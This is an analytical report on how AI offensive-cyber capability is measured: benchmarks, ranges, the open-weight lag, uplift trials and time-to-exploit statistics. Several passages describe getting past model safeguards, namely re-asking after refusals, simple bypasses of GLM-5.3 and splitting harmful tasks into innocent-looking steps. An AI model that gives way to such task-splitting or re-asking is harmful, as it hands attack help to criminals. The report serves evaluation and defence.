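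Training a model on exercises similar to a test can produce real skill, but it can also raise the model's score by more than it raises its ability on unfamiliar targets. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came behind both on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's results look more likely to carry over to unfamiliar targets, since Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train it for hacking and that the ability came from better reasoning about code.

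Tests probably overstate capability most because their targets are passive. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. The range's designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 finding from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model that finishes an undefended range in three runs out of ten might therefore finish a defended one much less often. AISI's newer ranges partly test this, but antivirus software is still far from equivalent to a security team that can cut off an intruder partway through an attack. RAND's researchers have also called for tests with active defenders.

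Other testing choices lower scores. When AISI estimates time horizons, it uses simple scaffolding and a low token cap so that old and new models remain comparable, and it says this understates what the newest models can do. A real attacker has no reason to accept either limit. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the end of its 100 million token budget.

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that fails it, so a refusal can look like inability. CAISI and AISI therefore test US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This gives a better estimate of the model's ability, but a worse estimate of what a criminal with an ordinary account would get from it. For open-weight models, the gap between the two is small. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Fasano, Fleischer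 and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open models is consistent with their result.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model that finishes 3 runs out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, by a standard 95% confidence interval. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 runs and Mythos 5 finished 2, which is decent evidence that both can do something no model could do a year earlier, but no evidence that Kimi is better.

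Scores are also misleading when a test is saturated. Once most leading models pass it, the test can no longer distinguish a small improvement from a huge one, and a flat line near 100% may look like a plateau in capability. Some tests are not yet saturated. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, the harder of two test sets. A first success there would be more informative than a gain of a few points on a CTF suite.

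### Which result would show a novel capability?

Most of these tests could not detect a novel capability. The tester needs to know that a task can be solved, and usually knows because a person has solved it or designed the solution. A 12-hour horizon means that a model can do tasks that take an expert 12 hours. If the horizon rises to 12 days, much more expert work could be automated, which matters for productivity and diffusion, but every task on the scale will still be one that people can do. Similarly, a model that finishes "Zero Energy" will have followed a route that AISI's experts designed.

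A test can show a new capability only if human competitors fail it. A laboratory could give several of the best human teams months and a generous budget to break into a hardened, actively defended system, using ordinary software tools but no comparable AI. If they all failed and a model then broke in repeatedly, by a route that reviewers could check, the model's speed would be a poor explanation for its success. This test would be expensive, and the result would still depend on having recruited the right people, but it would bear directly on whether the definition is met.

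Discoveries in real software currently come closest to evidence of a capability inflection. Woodward and Rogoyski note Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview, working alone, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. But RAND's exploit records show that outsiders seldom found the same flaws, which suggests that most flaws stay hidden because nobody happens to look in the right place. A flaw that experts missed for years may therefore not have been beyond their ability to find. Stronger evidence would be a new class of flaw, or a combination of flaws that specialists could not reproduce even after being told where to look.

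Results are harder to classify when speed itself creates an opening. Software developers sometimes publish a fix in their source code before they send the update to users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An exploit is worth far less once the update has arrived, so an attacker who can always finish before then has a capability that a slower one lacks. However, the fastest of RAND's specialists could also have finished in time, so the result is a large productivity gain and a possible route to diffusion.

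Testing the argument that greater scale can change the kind of threat, not just its size, requires another experiment, in which agents attack hundreds of differently built networks at once and researchers count how many are compromised before defenders react. Ten runs on one range can't answer that, but they do show how much an attack costs. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges cost about $42.

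### The open-weight lag as a lead time

When a closed model passes a test, its developer can still restrict who uses it and watch for misuse. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, giving selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Those controls stop mattering once an open-weight model can do the same things. The open-weight lag is the time between the closed model passing the test and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

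Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one performs most like and comparing the release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimated the lag from Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests.

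| Open-weight model | Performs like | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
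| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's new ranges | 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

The lag is longer on the range than on short tasks, which may mean that open models are worse at sustaining a long attack. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The lag also depends on which open model is tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

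A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be far less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It could not use any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run arbitrary code. Yet it got slightly further on "The Last Ones" than Opus 4.6, which was only five months older. The gap was wide because the frontier had moved so far in those months. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and a reader who saw only the gap in July might have overestimated how much time defenders had.

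A lead of four to seven months gives defenders little time. CISA gave US agencies about six months to meet its new patching deadlines in full, so an agency that began on the day a closed model showed a new ability might finish at about the time an open model caught up. The lead is often shorter, since most organisations cannot use a restricted model to look for their own flaws, and attackers may steal access to a closed model or jailbreak it. Waiting for tests of the open model would use up the remaining time. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before the planned release of its weights, and AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after that model's weights were released.

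## Does AI make people better at hacking in controlled trials?

Tests of agents working alone leave out the people who would use them. How much a criminal gains from a model may depend on how well they direct it, as well as on how capable it is. To measure how much AI helps people, researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them access to AI and set everyone the same hacking tasks. They call the difference between the two groups' results uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human performance "attributable to AI access".

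### What random assignment adds

Records of real attacks rarely show how much AI contributed to the attacker's success. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who often gave AI agents only vague instructions, but nobody can know how many of those companies the same person would have breached without AI. Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't is a poor substitute for a controlled trial, since the AI users may already be more motivated, richer or more skilled.

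A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be roughly equal in skill and determination, and in anything else that affects hacking but that nobody thought to measure. The average uplift is then:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If the difference is too large to be a fluke, AI is the likely cause.

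The researchers' other choices determine what the result applies to. A trial with students is weak evidence about state hackers. A chatbot that often refuses to answer gives different help from an agent that runs its own commands. The time limit and task difficulty also matter, because the trial can't detect uplift if everyone succeeds or everyone fails.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The comparison group in a trial, who work without AI, should therefore have a search engine, published exploits and the usual hacking software. Otherwise the measured uplift would include help that any attacker can find on the web.

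### RAND's trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial on people below expert level. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave 157 novices and more technical participants three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete break-in. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

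On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant across the three chains and skill groups.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates. Participants were randomly assigned to use AI, but the times cover only those who finished, and AI may have affected who did. AI could look less useful than it was if it helped some weaker participants to finish slowly, or more useful if it mainly helped people who were already quick.

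Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. If that is right, 2025 models may have affected how many people attempt an attack more than how many complete one.

Half of the AI group had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the group. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. A criminal using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not have lost that time, though the best open-weight models of 2025 were less capable.

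### Could the trial have detected a real effect?

A statistically insignificant difference is one that chance could fairly easily produce even if AI had no effect. It is evidence against an effect only if the trial was large enough to detect that effect. A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

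n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Suppose that 30% of novices finish the easiest chain without AI and 48% finish with it, a gain of 18 points:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.0324 ≈ 111

The trial would need about 111 novices per group, or 222 in total, which is more participants than RAND had across all skill levels. The 30% baseline is an assumption, but a 10% baseline would still require about 71 per group.

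If about half of RAND's participants were novices, there were about 40 novices in each group. With the 30% baseline, the trial would have had only a 39% chance of detecting a real gain of 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around that gain would run from about −3 to +39 points, which includes both no effect and a doubling of the completion rate.

Detecting the smaller effects would have required far more participants. Detecting a 5-point gain among technical participants, from the same 30% baseline, would take about 1,370 people per group. Showing that novices gain 13 points more than technical people would take about 420 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,700 in total.

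The harder chains provide better evidence, because almost everyone with AI failed. If one person out of 78 with AI finished a chain, the true completion rate would probably be below about 7%. That is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable ordinary people to complete the harder attacks in the time available, though they may have helped with the easy one.

### The same challenges with newer models

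This conclusion was out of date before RAND published it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

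The difference on the harder challenges is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. The models had improved, and an agent that ran its own commands had also replaced a chatbot that told people what to type. Researchers could separate the two effects by running GPT-5 as an agent and letting people use Opus 4.6 only as a chatbot.

The re-test is also not a randomised comparison of people. RAND's researchers did the prompting, and unlike a novice, they knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stalled process. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That seems likely, given how little the researchers had to do, but they didn't test it with novices. One model also built on another model's earlier progress on the target.

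A person working with an AI can get worse results than the AI would alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet, and beat experts on several tests, but the models often did better still on their own. If the same is true of hacking puzzles, a trial of people using AI could underestimate what a novice can achieve by letting the agent work alone.

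Recruiting people, running the sessions and analysing the results takes months, so the models in a trial are old by the time it is published. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month. RAND published the trial on 28 May and the re-test four weeks later. It would have been hard for RAND to do this much faster.

Other trials are also dated because they tested older models. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how AI helps people with reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Their participants used models from the generation of GPT-4o. By October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, had given two programs from that study to agents working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the best human group, or beat it,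 on a seven-point scale. In biology, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that its models had often given wrong advice where newer models are more often right.

A finding of no uplift applies only to the models and tools tested, but a finding of large uplift remains useful for longer because attackers can usually keep using a model at least as good. Researchers can start trials sooner after a model's release if they prepare the tasks and software in advance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and the solutions they document include standard libraries of tasks and testing systems with recorded versions.

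### Experienced testers against a whole network

RAND's participants were below expert level and used chatbots. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a trial with people who had experience of penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. They sorted 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. This matching makes a small trial more reliable, because a few strong testers can't all end up in the same group by chance. In each group, thirteen people had sustained or extensive experience and one was at the lowest level.

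Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated network, knowing only its entry address and which parts they had permission to test. The outer zone faced the internet and had a filter against web attacks. Three internal zones, for the office, operations and core systems, were behind a firewall. The AI group used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. Two experts scored each verified finding from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a machine or its main function, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

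| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Verified findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely if AI made no difference. The 50-percentage-point gap in the share of people who reached the internal network is also hard to attribute to chance, though with 20 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 76 points. Yu and colleagues put the cost of the model at about 5% of what they paid participants, or roughly $7.50 per participant.

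AI seems to have helped people get into the internal network more than it helped them once they were there. Among those who got in, people with AI had findings on an average of 7.77 machines and services across the network, compared with 8.00 for people without it. But only three people got in without AI, compared with thirteen with it, and those three were probably unusually skilled. AI may have helped less exceptional testers reach their level.

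The size of the gap may also depend on this particular network. Twelve of the thirteen people with AI who got in used the same vulnerable web application. Two of the three who got in without AI went through a network gateway that nobody with AI managed to exploit. If the designers had patched the web application, the AI group's success rate might have been much lower, or the agents might have found another route. Testing this would require trials on several different networks.

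Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a person. It scored 76, above the average for people with AI, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one web application, where it collected 22 findings that didn't get it any further. People with AI intervened 1,131 times in all, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do next. One participant kept going after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and the agent then found a way in, while another accepted a similar report and stopped.

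This suggests that people add more in an open-ended network than in RAND's challenges, because someone has to decide which leads are worth following. But a single failed run is weak evidence, because even an agent that succeeds two times out of three will fail a third of its runs. A stronger model might also choose its leads better.

The AI group did worse in two ways that matter to a legitimate tester. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of its reported findings, compared with about a fifth for people without AI. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI tested systems outside the permitted scope, compared with two of those without it. A criminal would care less about either problem, since a false finding wastes only a little time and no system is off limits. The extra activity might reveal the attacker on a monitored network, but the trial didn't measure that.

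This is strong evidence of a productivity gain, since people with AI found almost three times as much in the same eight hours. It is weaker evidence of diffusion. With AI, more of the experienced testers reached a point that only a few could reach unaided, but the trial had no novices, so we can't tell from it whether AI would get an unskilled person that far.

The trial provides almost no evidence of a novel capability. Three people got into the internal network without AI, and the person with the best score didn't use it either. The AI group made 58 findings that nobody in the unaided group made, but that could be because it got through more work. The trial didn't test how many of these the unaided group would have found with another 16 hours. The unaided group also made 16 findings that the AI group missed, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

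A competition run by the training company Hack The Box had a similar result among the top teams. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams with AI worked faster, but the best human team solved more challenges. AI can raise average performance a great deal without outperforming the best people.

### Do beginners gain the most?

AI narrows the skill gap if it helps weak performers more than strong ones. This effect, called skill-levelling, would be a sign of diffusion. In RAND's trial, novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, which fits this pattern, but the trial was too small to establish it.

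Basque and colleagues provide stronger evidence from reverse engineering. They recruited 24 novices and 24 experts, gave each person two programs to analyse, and let them use AI on one, chosen at random. They scored how much each person understood per minute. Novices improved by about 98% with AI, to a rate not statistically different from the experts', while experts gained little. But understanding a program of about 450 lines is only one part of an attack, and with 24 people in each group, the study could have missed some difference between novices and experts.

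In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied the least skilled attackers, who mostly run other people's code. They designed eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically attempt and divided each into small steps. Across 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They did better on seven of the eight tasks.

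A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with AI code would get further than a person without it, with a confidence interval of 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no effect. A person could also get further by completing one more step without completing the attack.

Among Che and colleagues' participants who worked both with and without AI, weaker performers closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task are often partly unlucky and tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

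The study also shows how much refusals depend on what people ask. Che and colleagues tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when a harmful task was split into a series of innocent-looking steps, but half of RAND's AI users had requests refused. A novice may not know how to divide up an attack, so experience with models could give some attackers an advantage over others.

In a three-day competition with 36 challenges, Hack The Box found that experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them (IT Brief New Zealand, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, 2026). The comparison covered 120 teams with agents and 958 without. Agents weren't assigned at random, so beginners who chose to rely on one may have been weaker than beginners who didn't.

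There is another explanation, which would apply even in a perfect trial. The gain in percentage points depends on how hard the task is for the person. Suppose AI doubles everyone's odds of success:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 30% | 46% | 16 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points |

On an easy task, novices might succeed 30% of the time without AI and experts 80%, so novices have more room to improve and gain more. On a hard task, novices might start at 2% and experts at 30%. If AI raises both rates by the same proportion, experts gain more percentage points. RAND's easiest chain and Hack The Box's competition could therefore have produced opposite patterns even if AI had the same underlying effect in both.

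A more useful test for detecting diffusion is whether novices with AI do as well on a realistic attack as skilled people without it. Basque and colleagues found something close to this for one task, but none of these trials has shown it for a complete attack on a defended network.

### The trial that is still missing

RAND's trial included tasks that almost everyone failed, but it had no experts or agents. Yu and colleagues' trial included experienced people and an agent, but some people could break into the network without AI. To detect a novel capability, a trial would have to give experts current agents and set them targets that they can't break into without AI.

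The requirement that trials use current models is hard to meet. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. The range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026). None of the trials above gave people models this capable.

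To run a decisive trial, organisers could build several new networks, patch them fully and hire security teams to defend them. The defenders should not know which intruders are using AI. They should have AI themselves, since tests of attack alone leave out what AI does for defence, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. The organisers would pair experts by past performance and randomly give one of each pair an AI agent, as Yu and colleagues did. Experts with agents would have a week to attack the networks, while those without would have two months and every conventional tool. Novices with agents, novices without them and agents working alone would attack the same networks.

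The extra time for unaided experts is there to separate speed from capability:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Experts with agents break in within a week, and unaided experts manage it within two months | A productivity gain |
| Novices with agents break in where novices alone fail and unaided experts succeed | Diffusion |
| Experts with agents break in repeatedly, and unaided experts still fail after two months | A novel capability, if more time and money would not have changed the result |
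| Agents alone do as well as experts with agents | Skilled labour no longer limits this kind of attack |

Such a trial might need fewer people than RAND's, because a new capability should produce a large difference. If 5% of unaided experts and 50% of experts with agents broke in, a trial with 20 people in each group would have almost a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Assuming experts cost $1,000 a day each, hiring 20 for 40 working days and 20 for five would cost $900,000, excluding networks, defenders and models. A government could manage that, though it would be a lot for a university.

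Experts are willing to take part in experiments of this kind, at least short ones. IARPA (2025), the US intelligence agencies' research body, had 34 experienced testers attack a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. The experiment tested whether a psychological trigger affected their decisions, not whether AI helped them.

It would be harder to find experts who are used to working without AI. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used it for that work in the past year. An expert who suddenly loses a familiar tool may perform worse than one who never had it, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving unaided experts time to practise without AI, and could record their screens to check that they don't use it.

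The trial would also have to keep up with new models. The organisers could keep the unaided experts' results as a baseline and repeat only the AI part whenever a much stronger model appears, which would take weeks instead of most of a year. The later comparisons would no longer be strictly randomised, so a few new unaided experts should join each round to check that the baseline still holds. The organisers would also have to keep the networks secret between rounds so that the answers don't end up in newer models' training data.

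## Are attackers exploiting flaws sooner, and is AI the reason?

Unlike laboratory tests and trials, which measure what people could do with AI, the time to exploit is measured from real attacks. Published figures for it have fallen steeply, but most of the fall came before AI agents could write working exploits, and a good deal of it comes from how analysts choose and date the flaws they count. CERT-EU nonetheless cites the drop in Mandiant's average, from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven in 2025, to support its view that AI tools are breaking the traditional patch cycle. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* credits AI with the fall in another series.

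### One attack can have several times to exploit

The time to exploit is the date of the first known exploitation minus the date of disclosure. Analysts have to decide which date to use for each, and their choice can determine whether the result is positive or negative. Suppose a researcher publicly describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers first use it on 5 March, the vendor releases a patch on 10 March and the CVE record appears on 12 March. The time to exploit is 4 days counted from the public description, −5 days from the patch and −7 days from the CVE record.

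Such gaps are common enough to affect an average. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, studied 60 flaws for Mandiant and found that patches came out about nine days after disclosure on average, although 59% came out on the same day. CVE records can be late too. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) uses the CVE's publication date but notes that a flaw exploited on that day isn't always a zero-day.

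The end date also varies. It can be the day of the first observed attack, the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, or the day somebody published exploit code. The Zero Day Clock, a public website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, uses the earliest date from any of its exploit sources. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts the days until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue, so its figure would fall if CISA's staff listed flaws faster.

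| Source | Start | End | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US National Vulnerability Database | Earliest date from any exploit source | Median of 0 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing in CISA's catalogue | Median of 5 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days |

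Because these results differ so much, the level of any one series means little. A trend within a series could still be informative, as long as the method and the mix of flaws stay the same.

### How an average can fall when nobody gets faster

The time to exploit roughly measures attackers' speed for an n-day, but for a zero-day it measures how long attackers used the flaw before the vendor disclosed or patched it. A zero-day's figure can become more negative without attackers becoming quicker, because the vendor took longer to release a patch or because investigators found traces of an earlier attack.

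Averaging the two kinds of flaw together creates a composition effect. Take ten flaws, of which attackers exploit seven 10 days after disclosure and three 30 days before it:

mean = (7 × 10 − 3 × 30) / 10 = −2 days

The next year the attackers work at exactly the same speeds, but six of the ten flaws are n-days and four are zero-days:

mean = (6 × 10 − 4 × 30) / 10 = −6 days

The mean has fallen by four days although nobody became faster. The median, the middle value when the flaws are put in order, is 10 days in both years. But the median is only safe from the composition effect for as long as n-days are in the majority:

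| N-days | Zero-days | Mean | Median | Mean for n-days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | −6 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | −14 | −30 | 10 |

Once zero-days make up more than half of the flaws, the median suddenly drops by 40 days. The Zero Day Clock would show this as a fall from 10 days to 0, because it sets negative values to zero when it calculates the median. Only the last column shows that the attackers' speed did not change.

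Discarding the most extreme values before averaging, as some analysts do, doesn't solve the problem. This trimmed mean can be negative even when attackers exploited most of the flaws after disclosure, although the security company StackHawk (2026) argues on its blog that it can't. If the example above had a thousand flaws in the same proportions, removing the top and bottom 5% would leave a mean of about −1.1 days, even though attackers exploited 70% of the flaws after disclosure.

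A larger share of zero-days might mean that attackers are finding more flaws nobody else knows about, which would be an important sign in its own right. It could equally reflect better detection of zero-day attacks, which Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions as a possible reason for the high share in 2023. Either way, the number of zero-days is a better measure of zero-day exploitation than an average that mixes them with n-days.

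### What happened inside Mandiant's series

Mandiant's series is the longest, and its early reports give enough detail to examine more than the mean. The table combines figures from Metrick and colleagues with those in Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, Help Net Security's article and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, which covers the same 2023 analysis. The last column's figures for 2018–19 and 2021–22 are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

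| Flaws from | Number | Mean time to exploit | Zero-days | N-days exploited within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 63 days | 58% | About 64% |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 32 days | 62% | About 31% |
| 2023 | 138 | 5 days | 70% | 56% |

The mean time to exploit fell throughout, but attackers did not get steadily faster at exploiting n-days. They exploited them about as quickly in 2018–19 as in 2023, and more slowly in between. The share exploited within a week was about 29% in both periods, although the 2018–19 percentages are rough because the sample contains only about 25 n-days. Mandiant's analysts also saw signs of the slowdown when they compared 2021–22 with the period just before it, writing that n-day timelines "may have grown slightly" while the mean fell from 44 to 32 days.

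The method also changed. Metrick and colleagues included any flaw that attackers first exploited during their study period, however old it was. Two of those flaws, with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, had their first known exploitation in 2019. The later studies covered only flaws disclosed in the years under review, so they could not include a nine-year gap between disclosure and exploitation.

One very late exploit can greatly raise the average of a small sample. A flaw first exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws, and one exploited after seven years adds about 43. Together they add more than the 63-day mean. If the mean came from those 60 flaws, either Mandiant left these two out or the rest already averaged well below zero in 2018–19.

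Unpatched flaws cause a similar problem at the other end. If an exploited flaw still has no patch, its time to exploit becomes more negative every day. In the 2021–22 study, Mandiant stopped the count for seven such flaws at the end of the year. Duo reports that the mean would otherwise have been 20 days rather than 32. A decision about 3% of the flaws therefore raised the mean by 12 days, as much as it had fallen since the previous period.

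The largest drop in the mean, from 32 days to five, fairly clearly comes mostly from a fall in late exploits. In 2021–22, attackers first exploited 23 flaws more than six months after disclosure, compared with two in 2023. If those exploits came after 300 days on average, they added 28 days to the earlier mean and four to the later one, which would account for 24 of the 27 days. The rise in the zero-day share also lowered the mean, but the two effects overlap, because replacing an n-day with a zero-day lowers the mean so much mainly when late n-days are included.

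The 2023 figures contain some evidence that attackers got faster. The share of n-days exploited within a month rose from 31% to 56%, though this only returned it to about its 2018–19 level. CPO Magazine also reports that Mandiant had data showing attackers moving faster to beat patching cycles.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean fell further after 2023, to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. More zero-days can't be the whole explanation, because Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The remaining explanations are that attackers exploited n-days sooner, that fewer late n-days entered the sample, or that zero-day attacks ran for longer before a patch. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) presents the fall as an acceleration of zero-day exploitation,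 including attacks on network devices that ordinary security software can't monitor. Attacks on those devices might well go unnoticed for longer, which would also lower the mean.

### Why recent years always look faster

Exploits that come long after disclosure may be missing from recent figures because they haven't happened yet, a problem statisticians call censoring. A flaw disclosed in 2018 has had eight years to be exploited for the first time, while a flaw disclosed in late 2025 has had about one.

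Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws disclosed each year, four of them after 10 days and six after 700 days. An analyst who looks at a cohort (the flaws disclosed in one year) three years later sees all ten exploited, with a median of 700 days. In a cohort that is only one year old, the analyst sees only the four that were exploited quickly, with a median of 10 days. A chart of the two cohorts would show the median falling from 700 days to 10, even though attackers had not become any faster.

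The Zero Day Clock is especially prone to this effect because it groups flaws by cohort year. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports the Clock's results from 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days in 2018, 68 in 2021, 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. Over the same period, the share of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. Because that share was more than half in 2025, the Clock's method gives a median of zero, however long attackers take to exploit the remaining flaws.

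The high starting point is doubtful too. CISA's catalogue, one of the Clock's sources, opened on 3 November 2021. If the catalogue provides the earliest exploitation date for a flaw published in 2018, the time to exploit is at least 1,038 days, even if attackers used the flaw the week it came out. The minimum is 673 days for a flaw from 2019, 307 for one from 2020 and zero for one published after the catalogue opened. These minimums fall every year regardless of how quickly attackers act. Other sources will have supplied earlier dates for some flaws, so it is hard to say how much of the 771 days comes from the catalogue's late start.

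Mayoral-Vilches also cites a close fit between the medians and an exponential curve that reaches one day by 2028. The fit is not very informative, because the 2018 value is so much larger than the others that any curve with a steep early drop would fit closely. The measured median also reached zero three years before the curve reaches one day.

The Clock's values for past years can change. Resilient Cyber describes an earlier version, with 3,515 pairs, that gave a median of 84 days for 2021. The later version gives 68 days, a large change for a year that had ended long before, especially since the whole dataset had grown by only 34 pairs.

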